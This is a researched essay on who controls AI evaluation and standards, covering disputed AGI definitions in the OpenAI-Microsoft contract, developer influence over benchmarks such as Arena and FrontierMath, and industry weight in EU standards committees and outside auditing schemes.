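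Anthropic's policy says that third parties, rather than the companies themselves, should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Rival definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but it has never had one agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several definitions that measure quite different things. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. A group of 33 authors uses a theory from human intelligence testing to assess whether a system matches a well-educated adult. The researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI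 in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Aguilera Briones applied these approaches to one claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim was supported under the performance definition but not under the tests of human-like abilities and learning efficiency. Under the economic definition, the result was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, so newer models would probably do better on several of the measures, but higher scores wouldn't show which measure to use. The exercise is a demonstration by one author, who chose and scored the definitions alone.

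Its more useful part is a set of questions Aguilera Briones asks about authority: who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it. For most uses of "AGI", the answers affect little beyond publicity, but for several years the term also determined what OpenAI owed its largest investor.

### AGI in the Microsoft contract

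Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. In return for this and later investments, it received rights to use OpenAI's "pre-AGI technology" only, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The purpose was to stop a commercial partner from controlling a technology that OpenAI expected to transform the world. The arrangement also meant that OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights to later technology by declaring that it had reached AGI, a term whose meaning was disputed.

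In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to verify than general intelligence, and the figure protected Microsoft from OpenAI declaring AGI early. But profit is a poor proxy for intelligence, because a popular but limited product might earn $100 billion, while a far more capable system that OpenAI gave away might never do so.

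OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a more conventional business. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. But confirmation of AGI would still end OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft, and could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI, which stood to gain from one, could no longer certify it itself. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply, so most of Aguilera Briones's questions still had no public answer.

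In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended their deal again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft's license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Fixed dates replaced AGI as a basis for sharing money, after the companies had spent seven years trying to define it well enough for that purpose.

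## Who writes, funds and sees AI benchmarks, 2023–2026

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with dates in their contract, but customers, investors and journalists still want to know how good a model is, and they mostly rely on benchmarks. Developers put their best scores in launch announcements because a high score can bring sales and investment. A developer can get a high score without falsifying it, since someone has to choose the tasks, the scoring, the number of attempts, the tools and who may see the answers, and different reasonable choices put different models first.

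### How honest scores can disagree

The choice of tasks matters most when the leading models have similar scores. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Both companies could truthfully advertise a lead, OpenAI in mathematics and Anthropic in software engineering.

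Developers can also leave tasks out. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 had solved 54.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. This score excluded 23 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI disclosed that counting them as failures would lower the score to 52.1 percent.

Extra attempts usually raise a score. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7 percent of the same test with one attempt per task, and 80.2 percent when it made several attempts and a second model picked the best. Extra computing has a similar effect. First Proof (2026), an independent test of research mathematics, found that GPT-6 Astra on its own answered 7 of 10 problems correctly for $36, while ProofCouncil, a program built on the same model, answered 9 for $1,888.

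Rules on tools and length can also favor one model over another. In FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a model may run Python code and use up to a million tokens on each problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A smaller token limit would hurt models that do best when they reason at great length.

FrontierMath gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong or missing one, so guessing cannot lower a score. In October 2026, First Proof introduced negative marks to encourage systems to leave a problem blank rather than answer it wrongly. A developer whose model often guesses would prefer FrontierMath's scoring.

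### Counting wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate". The rate measures how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

The measure leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59 percent is not necessarily more than five times worse than a rate of 11 percent. For example, a hypothetical model with a 59 percent rate might answer 92 percent of questions correctly, while another with an 11 percent rate might answer 50 percent correctly.

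| Out of 100 questions | 59 percent rate | 11 percent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 59% of 8 = 4.7 | 11% of 50 = 5.5 |
| No answer | 3.3 | 44.5 |

The model with the higher hallucination rate gives slightly fewer wrong answers and many more correct ones, but this depends on the questions. If both models answered only 20 percent of a harder set correctly and their hallucination rates stayed the same, that model would give about 47 wrong answers per hundred questions and the other about 9. People deciding which model to trust need to know how often each one is wrong on questions like theirs. The hallucination rate is more useful to a developer trying to train a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong.

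### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. People commonly call Arena a benchmark, although it has no fixed questions or answer key. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic routinely cite its rankings when they release models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

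Arena estimates each model's strength from the models it beat and how strong they were. On its scale, a model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53 percent of the votes between them, not counting ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected random contests from the website between January and March 2025 to identify unreleased models competing under false names. Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had tested 10, and academic laboratories had tested none. A developer could see how all its variants scored, release one variant, and leave the other scores unpublished.

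Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete in Arena. They started the study after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment on how much private testing could raise a company's score on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

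The study also found that some developers received much more data from Arena than others. Google's models received an estimated 19.2 percent of it and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. This data is valuable because it lets developers train on real users' requests. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model's win rate among human voters would also have doubled.

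### The value of picking the best of 27

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each variant meets different voters and opponents, so its measured score includes a random error. If the standard error, the typical size of that error, is 10 points, a single variant has about a 2 percent chance of scoring at least 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about 46 percent.

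On average, the best of 27 such scores is about 2 standard errors, or 20 points, above the true value. A company that tests only one variant gets no such gain on average. The published score comes from real votes, but readers will misinterpret it unless they know about the other 26 scores.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues reported margins of about 20 points either way for the two identical copies, or roughly two standard errors.

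The advantage shrinks as new votes arrive, because the lucky variant is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. If Arena collects as many votes after release as before and combines them, the expected error falls from 20 points to 10. If it collects nine times as many, the error falls to 2.

### Arena's reply and its present rules

Arena calculated that 50 private tests and 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, which would fade to zero as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues' simulation had produced much larger gains, but their study reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Arena correctly objected that these figures depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed.

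It also replied that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the study's criticism, because a company that can test privately and choose what to publish can benefit from this kind of random difference.

Arena's better argument is that private testing helps developers find models people like. If one variant really is better, releasing it improves the product as well as the score. Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. By Arena's count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues thought that only some developers had known they could test several variants at once. They documented who used the policy but did not show that Meta or Google had pressed Arena to adopt it.

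Arena also pointed out that it published scores only for publicly available models. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena had not addressed the most interesting point, the scores that companies could keep unpublished.

In April 2025, Meta entered Arena's ranking with a version of Llama 4 customized to appeal to human voters, which differed from the version people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the downloadable version to the ranking, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", as Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap*.

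Arena has since fixed part of the problem. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. A developer that releases a model early through Arena must confirm in writing that the public release will be the same model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which addresses another of the study's criticisms. But developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

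Arena also has more money at stake now. It became a company in April 2025 and began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that September. By June 2026 these sales were running at $100 million a year, and in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Some of its customers are companies it ranks. There is no evidence that their payments have changed any ranking, but they give Arena a reason to avoid rules that its largest customers would dislike.

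### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. On December 20 OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported that it had solved just over 25 percent of the problems, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models, according to Fortune (2025). The public did not know until that day that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark.

Epoch added a sentence to its paper that day acknowledging OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark", as bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noted. The sentence did not cover what OpenAI owned or could see. Those details became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online that nobody had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's role.

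Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had asked for that permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3. The contract would have let Epoch tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

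In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch wrote that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only in a "verbal agreement". One reader advised getting the promise in writing. Epoch also said it was still preparing a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

OpenAI denied that it had trained o3 on the problems or used them to guide its development. No public evidence contradicts this, but outsiders had no way to check it when the score came out. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and scored it at about 10 percent. The released model was different from the one shown in December, and the two tests used different problems and possibly different amounts of computing, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated.

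A developer can benefit from seeing a test even without training on it, because it learns which skills will count. Cigarette makers similarly knew exactly how the smoking machine would puff. OpenAI's rivals did not have the same access to FrontierMath. This still does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because there is no evidence that OpenAI steered the choice of problems towards its own models' strengths.

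In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch released a new version on June 12, after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, which together made up 42 percent of the original set. Keeping the problems secret probably delayed the discovery of the errors, because few outsiders could read them.

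By then the benchmark was nearly exhausted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a 98 percent score on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems in the corrected version. On September 12 Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, but Tier 4 now does little to distinguish the best models from one another.

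Epoch has since helped to build a test whose answers nobody knew. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and four other models solved none. Because the list is fixed, readers can also see the failures, which companies usually leave out when they announce that AI has solved a famous problem.

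### Benchmarks that developers wrote themselves

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a repaired version of SWE-bench, a test by Princeton researchers. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a software project and checks its fix with automated tests. OpenAI hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks. They found that many descriptions were too vague and that some of the automated tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI kept 500 tasks. The same GPT-4o model scored 16 percent on the original test and 33 percent on the repaired one.

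The repair was useful to everyone, and rival developers soon adopted the new version. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same. The company had examined 138 tasks that its models often failed and found serious flaws in about 59 percent of them. It also found that the training data of leading models from several companies had included some of the tasks and solutions. Anthropic's models narrowly led the test at the time, so abandoning it may have suited OpenAI. But the tasks are public, so other researchers can check whether the flaws are real.

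OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, from September 2025, tests models on office work such as legal briefs, engineering plans and nursing care plans. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the human in just under half of the comparisons, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in about two-fifths. OpenAI attributed Claude's lead partly to the appearance of its documents and slides.

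Developers still use GDPval, but its choice of occupations has critics. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that a test of the best models should cover the work where those models will matter most, rather than the largest parts of the economy. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This selection suits companies deciding whether to pay for an expensive model, but it is a poor basis for estimating how AI will affect most office workers. A developer could truthfully advertise its results on whichever test favoured its model.

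### The case for letting developers write tests

Good tests are expensive, and developers have the money to fund them. Epoch had approached several potential funders before it made its agreement with OpenAI, which also supplied technical expertise. First Proof needed thirty expert reviewers for two days to grade five systems on ten problems. Developers also know how their models fail and can see what customers ask for. A university team may not have the staff to collect hundreds of realistic tasks from lawyers and engineers, or access to a new model before its release.

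GDPval is also good evidence that a developer will sometimes publish a test that makes its own model look bad. OpenAI had done this before with SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than OpenAI's models. These results suggest that OpenAI did not write the tests only to advertise its current products.

But outsiders see only the tests a company chooses to publish. If it writes ten and releases three, readers have the same problem as with Arena's private variants. A test that a company loses today can also help it later, because it has already decided the skill matters and can train its next model to do better. OpenAI reported a GDPval score of about 71 percent for GPT-5.2 less than three months after publishing the test. Some of that gain was surely real progress at office work, which was the purpose of the test.

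Developers' contributions are most valuable when they include the tasks, the scoring code and every model's results, because other people can then find mistakes, as OpenAI did in the Princeton test. However, publishing the tasks also lets future models train on them.

### What research on control of benchmarks has found

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a formal account of why companies would try to influence a test. It treats a benchmark as a weighted set of tasks and lets a company spend money to increase the weight on tasks that suit its model. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 70 in programming, while model B scores 75 and 83. With equal weights, A wins 80 to 79. If programming counts for 60 percent, B wins 79.8 to 78. Leaving out some of the mathematics tasks could have the same effect.

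Esposito and Zhang conclude from their assumptions that companies will try harder to influence a benchmark when more depends on the score and when its designers are easier to sway. This is plausible, but they don't observe any company doing it. Their data cover the pay of more than 1,000 professionals and come from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. The premium over workers' regular pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the argument that difficult tests cost more to write, but it can't show that companies have captured any of them.

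Branford and Kraft argue on philosophical grounds that benchmarks concentrate prestige and influence in wealthy laboratories and can be unjust even when nobody intends harm. Their firmest evidence comes from an earlier review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a disputed definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and slightly less than half came with no justification that they measured it. These weaknesses are serious, but carelessness could explain them as easily as the laboratories' power. Branford and Kraft also contend that the FrontierMath agreement undermined the conditions for trustworthy testing. This criticism is fair for the first o3 score, but less fair for the results Epoch later produced itself.

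*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) extends the argument from the tests to the computing power and model access researchers need to run them. Drawing on earlier scholarship, it argues that researchers who depend on a company for these resources may lose some independence even if the company never censors them. The concern is reasonable because a developer can influence which studies happen by deciding whose access to approve. The argument alone doesn't establish whether this has changed published results.

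Keeping a test secret to stop companies from training for it may not always make its scores more useful. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, using language models as the developers, funders and regulator in some runs. Hiding the test questions and their weights brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but moved them further apart on a few, because the hidden questions gave more weight to skills those customers valued less. Dave and colleagues built a mismatch between benchmarks and customers' needs into the simulation and present its results as hypotheses, not predictions about real companies.

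Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing the procedures, the evaluators' qualifications and the checks for leaked answers. First Proof can be more open because it uses new problems in each round. After grading its October 2026 round, it published the problems, solutions, referee reports, costs and system logs.

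## Standards committees and outside evaluators for AI, 2021–2026

A developer can ignore a benchmark it dislikes, but technical standards are harder to ignore in the European Union, where a company can show that it has obeyed certain laws by following the right standard. The EU's AI Act depends on such standards, written by private committees, to specify what its duties for high-risk systems mean in practice.

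### How a private document gains legal force

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have kept many product safety laws short by setting out only "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first asks one or more of Europe's three recognized standards bodies for a standard. A committee drafts it, the public can comment, and the national standards bodies vote. If the Commission finds that the text satisfies the law, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

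Publication creates a "presumption of conformity", so authorities treat a company that follows the standard as having met the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it has to show that its way is good enough. Most makers of high-risk AI systems can also assess their own products, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The standard will be these companies' main guide to what they must check.

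In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act took effect, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021.

Earlier standards of this kind covered matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI standards also have to protect fundamental rights, which is new. The Act requires that any risk remaining after safeguards be "acceptable", but no laboratory test can determine how much discrimination is acceptable. A standard could instead require a company to compare its hiring software's error rates for men and women and record what it did about any difference. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete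 every step and still cause the harm the standard was meant to prevent. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, concluded in 2023 that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to settle such political questions.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added others whom members had named in posts or who had described their role elsewhere online. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society groups. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Most of those firms had only one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

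The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also reported that more than 200 experts had registered, so the search had missed at least 57. If the committee had exactly 200 members, people from companies and consultancies could have made up between 39 and 68 percent of it. Consultants may well mention the committee online more than other members do, because they have services to sell, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such differences.

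A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform the public can't access, and the Commission didn't report how many members answered.

The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, depending on how the questionnaire classed consultants. On the campaigners' list, 38 percent of people worked directly for companies, and counting the 24 consultants as industry raises that share to 55 percent. Counting them as independents would instead give everyone else a 62 percent majority. Deciding how to class the consultants would require knowing who pays them, and they don't have to declare their clients.

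Only the national standards bodies can vote, and votes matter more than headcounts. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies. Some bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, so their figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count. Industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees, and only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the position its members agreed on, but also helps to shape it.

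One anonymous expert said that people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to "have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organization BEUC, described much the same thing on the record.

### The standard that companies did not get

Companies could already use an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organization manages its AI. The Microsoft employee who had edited it also became editor of the corresponding European work. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committees, large American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the ISO standard. Their approach resembled that of cigarette makers, who finished the technical work in CORESTA and sent it to ISO for approval.

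The main difficulty was that "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organization, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. If a company discovered that its hiring software unfairly rejected older applicants, the standard's definition would let it weigh the harm to applicants against the sales it would lose by fixing the software. The Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management. The committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and keep only what fitted the Act.

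The companies lost on this point despite having the advantages that usually go with capture, including numbers, money and an early draft. They lost largely because the Commission could refuse to give the standard legal force. Companies may still win less visible arguments, since more than a third of the committee's planned standards closely resembled international ones.

The dispute delayed work on quality management by over a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but they offered no documents as evidence, and rejecting an unsuitable standard also takes time. Other work was slow too. The committee had approved two documents on data quality and bias by 2024, but *Standardised bias?* notes that neither was a full standard. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level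 of detail and how the standards fitted together.

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. When it replied in February 2026, it had still not published a reference to any of them. The committee had meanwhile adopted a calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Time limits should speed up the work, but they are hardest on groups with only one or two staff to read every draft.

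The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards weren't ready. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the start to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

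Waiting was defensible, because without standards a small company would have had to guess what "acceptable" risk meant or pay lawyers to do so. But the postponement also gave companies at least sixteen more months without the duties, as the suspended peanut butter standards had given Skippy's maker more years at 87 percent. Making a law's duties wait for a private committee lets any group that can slow the committee delay those duties.

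The Commission could have avoided this dependence by writing the rules itself, since the AI Act allows it to issue "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. The legal scholars Yeung and Shaw recommend common specifications for politically contested digital standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to issue them, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

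### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU used a code of practice as a stopgap for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it is meeting its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and developers that don't sign have the same duties.

Independent chairs, most of them academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the drafts. Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. But model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. The chairs needed to hear what was technically possible, and companies may speak more openly without their critics present, but those critics then could not correct a misleading claim.

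The list of risks changed considerably between drafts. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four remained on the compulsory list. Automated research was no longer listed separately, and discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies could consider. The final version of July 2025 kept the four and included an instruction for companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

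This suited developers because it gave them more discretion over how to handle the risk of discrimination. There was also a legal argument for the change, because the Act ties "systemic risk" to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate. Companies could have asked for the change in the private workshops, but the meetings have no public record, so outsiders can't tell whether they did. Not every company liked the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

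The code's treatment of energy use has also drawn a complaint, and in February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that covered energy consumption reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

### NIST and the government institutes

American standards for AI are mostly voluntary, and private bodies write them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, advises on them and develops measurement methods. In 2023 the Biden administration created an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let it test their models before release, but it had no power to demand access or stop a release.

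The Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3, 2025. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) recounts that the announcement called the new center "pro-innovation, pro-science". The new name replaced "safety" with "standards", although the center's main work would still be evaluations.

The center's testing has had at least one clear benefit. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This is the company's own account, so it can't show what the center found elsewhere or what went unpublished.

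The success of American standards work is harder to judge. Lane (2026) found no shared method for measuring whether developing standards increases innovation or trust. Lane's report, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, was written for NIST but does not necessarily reflect the agency's views. It also cites NIST's observation that few projects in the main international AI committee concerned measurement, and that none tracked the social effects of AI systems already in use.

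Governments with similar institutes formed an international network in November 2024, hoping to make their national tests comparable. Members can compare methods and test models together, but the network can't regulate anyone. In their first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, members found that small differences in method could change the results.

### Whether an evaluation is a standard

Abdu and Jacobs, writing in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, object to treating evaluations as standards. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", which experts develop and a recognized organization usually approves. AI evaluations are technical, but they often lack this agreement and approval, since a company or research group can write one alone and publish it immediately.

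They also argue that AI has reversed the order used in most industries, where people first agree on what a product must do and then evaluate whether it does. AI developers often publish the evaluation first, and a good score comes to mean "safe" or "fair" without anyone having agreed to that definition. Since many evaluations exist, a company can choose the ones that suit it.

In this account, the confusion benefits companies because whoever writes a safety test begins to look like an authority on safety. OpenAI, for example, has presented its evaluations as part of "leading the way in safety" on subjects as varied as elections and child protection. A computer scientist may know how to count a chatbot's false statements about voting but know little about how they affect an election.

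Abdu and Jacobs argue convincingly that evaluations differ from standards, but less convincingly that confusing the two has affected policy. They analyze what companies and governments have written, and don't trace any particular law to the confusion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs treat his statement as an argument for delaying regulation, but it can be read more innocently, since it was also true. METR's difficulty in measuring Anthropic's progress three years later suggests that it still is.

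Calling fewer things standards would not solve the problem by itself. A committee agreed on the ISO cigarette test by consensus, and the test received official approval, but its results misled smokers for decades. Abdu and Jacobs accept that formal standards have often served industry, and that making evaluations more like standards could only give them more authority. They recommend agreeing on the goal before writing the test, and including experts on the harm and people the system affects.

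### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Several proposals would take some control of testing away from the companies. They differ most in who pays, who picks the evaluator, and how much the public gets to read.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the public may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | usually the company | usually the company | what the contract or the law allows |
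| Government evaluators inside companies | taxpayers, or companies through a fee | the government | findings without trade secrets or dangerous details |
| Disclosure of funding | no change | no change | who paid, and on what terms |
| Protected access for researchers | universities and foundations, sometimes with free use from the company | the researchers, or a body that approves them | the researchers' own findings |
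| Public seats on committees | in the EU, largely the EU budget | the public-interest groups | little about what happened in meetings |

An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to hire their own auditors to measure pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a random half of 473 factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund, and having some measurements repeated. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

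The experiment made all these changes together, so it can't show how much each one helped. It also relied on repeat measurements, which are simple when a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney. AI auditors have fewer agreed measurements to repeat. A central fund could still remove the financial pressure on them. Illinois now requires audits of frontier models, so it would be a natural place to try such a fund. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, but it depended on the company for access and could not publish much of its best evidence.

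Government evaluators could have legal rights to information that METR lacked, and the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would put such evaluators inside AI companies. The EU offers some evidence that public reviewers can be useful if they have the power to reject what they review. The Commission used to have the consultancy Ernst & Young assess draft standards in other fields. For the AI standards, it is relying on its own staff, who it says have the necessary expertise. This also avoids a possible conflict of interest, because Ernst & Young works for several companies in the industry and has people on JTC 21. The Commission had already shown that it was willing to reject a standard when it turned down ISO/IEC 42001.

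The arrangement has two weaknesses. A new administration can change the evaluators' priorities, as the renaming of the American institute suggests. And evaluators who work with a company's engineers every day may come to share their outlook or hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators between companies would make them less likely to adopt the engineers' outlook, but they would also know less about each company's systems.

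Disclosing funding is much easier. If Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's role when it announced FrontierMath, readers could have considered it before they saw the o3 score. But people don't always know how much to discount a biased source. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice, and the volunteers did not correct for it enough. Disclosure therefore works best when readers can also check the result.

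Corporate Europe Observatory wants a similar rule for standards committees. It asked for JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its members' employers, and for consultants to name their clients, following the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules forbid conflicts of interest and would exclude every company that makes AI. That is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it doesn't justify keeping the employers' names secret. The Commission also argued that releasing working documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests and that drafts are not yet law, but the debates that shape a standard are over by the time it has legal force.

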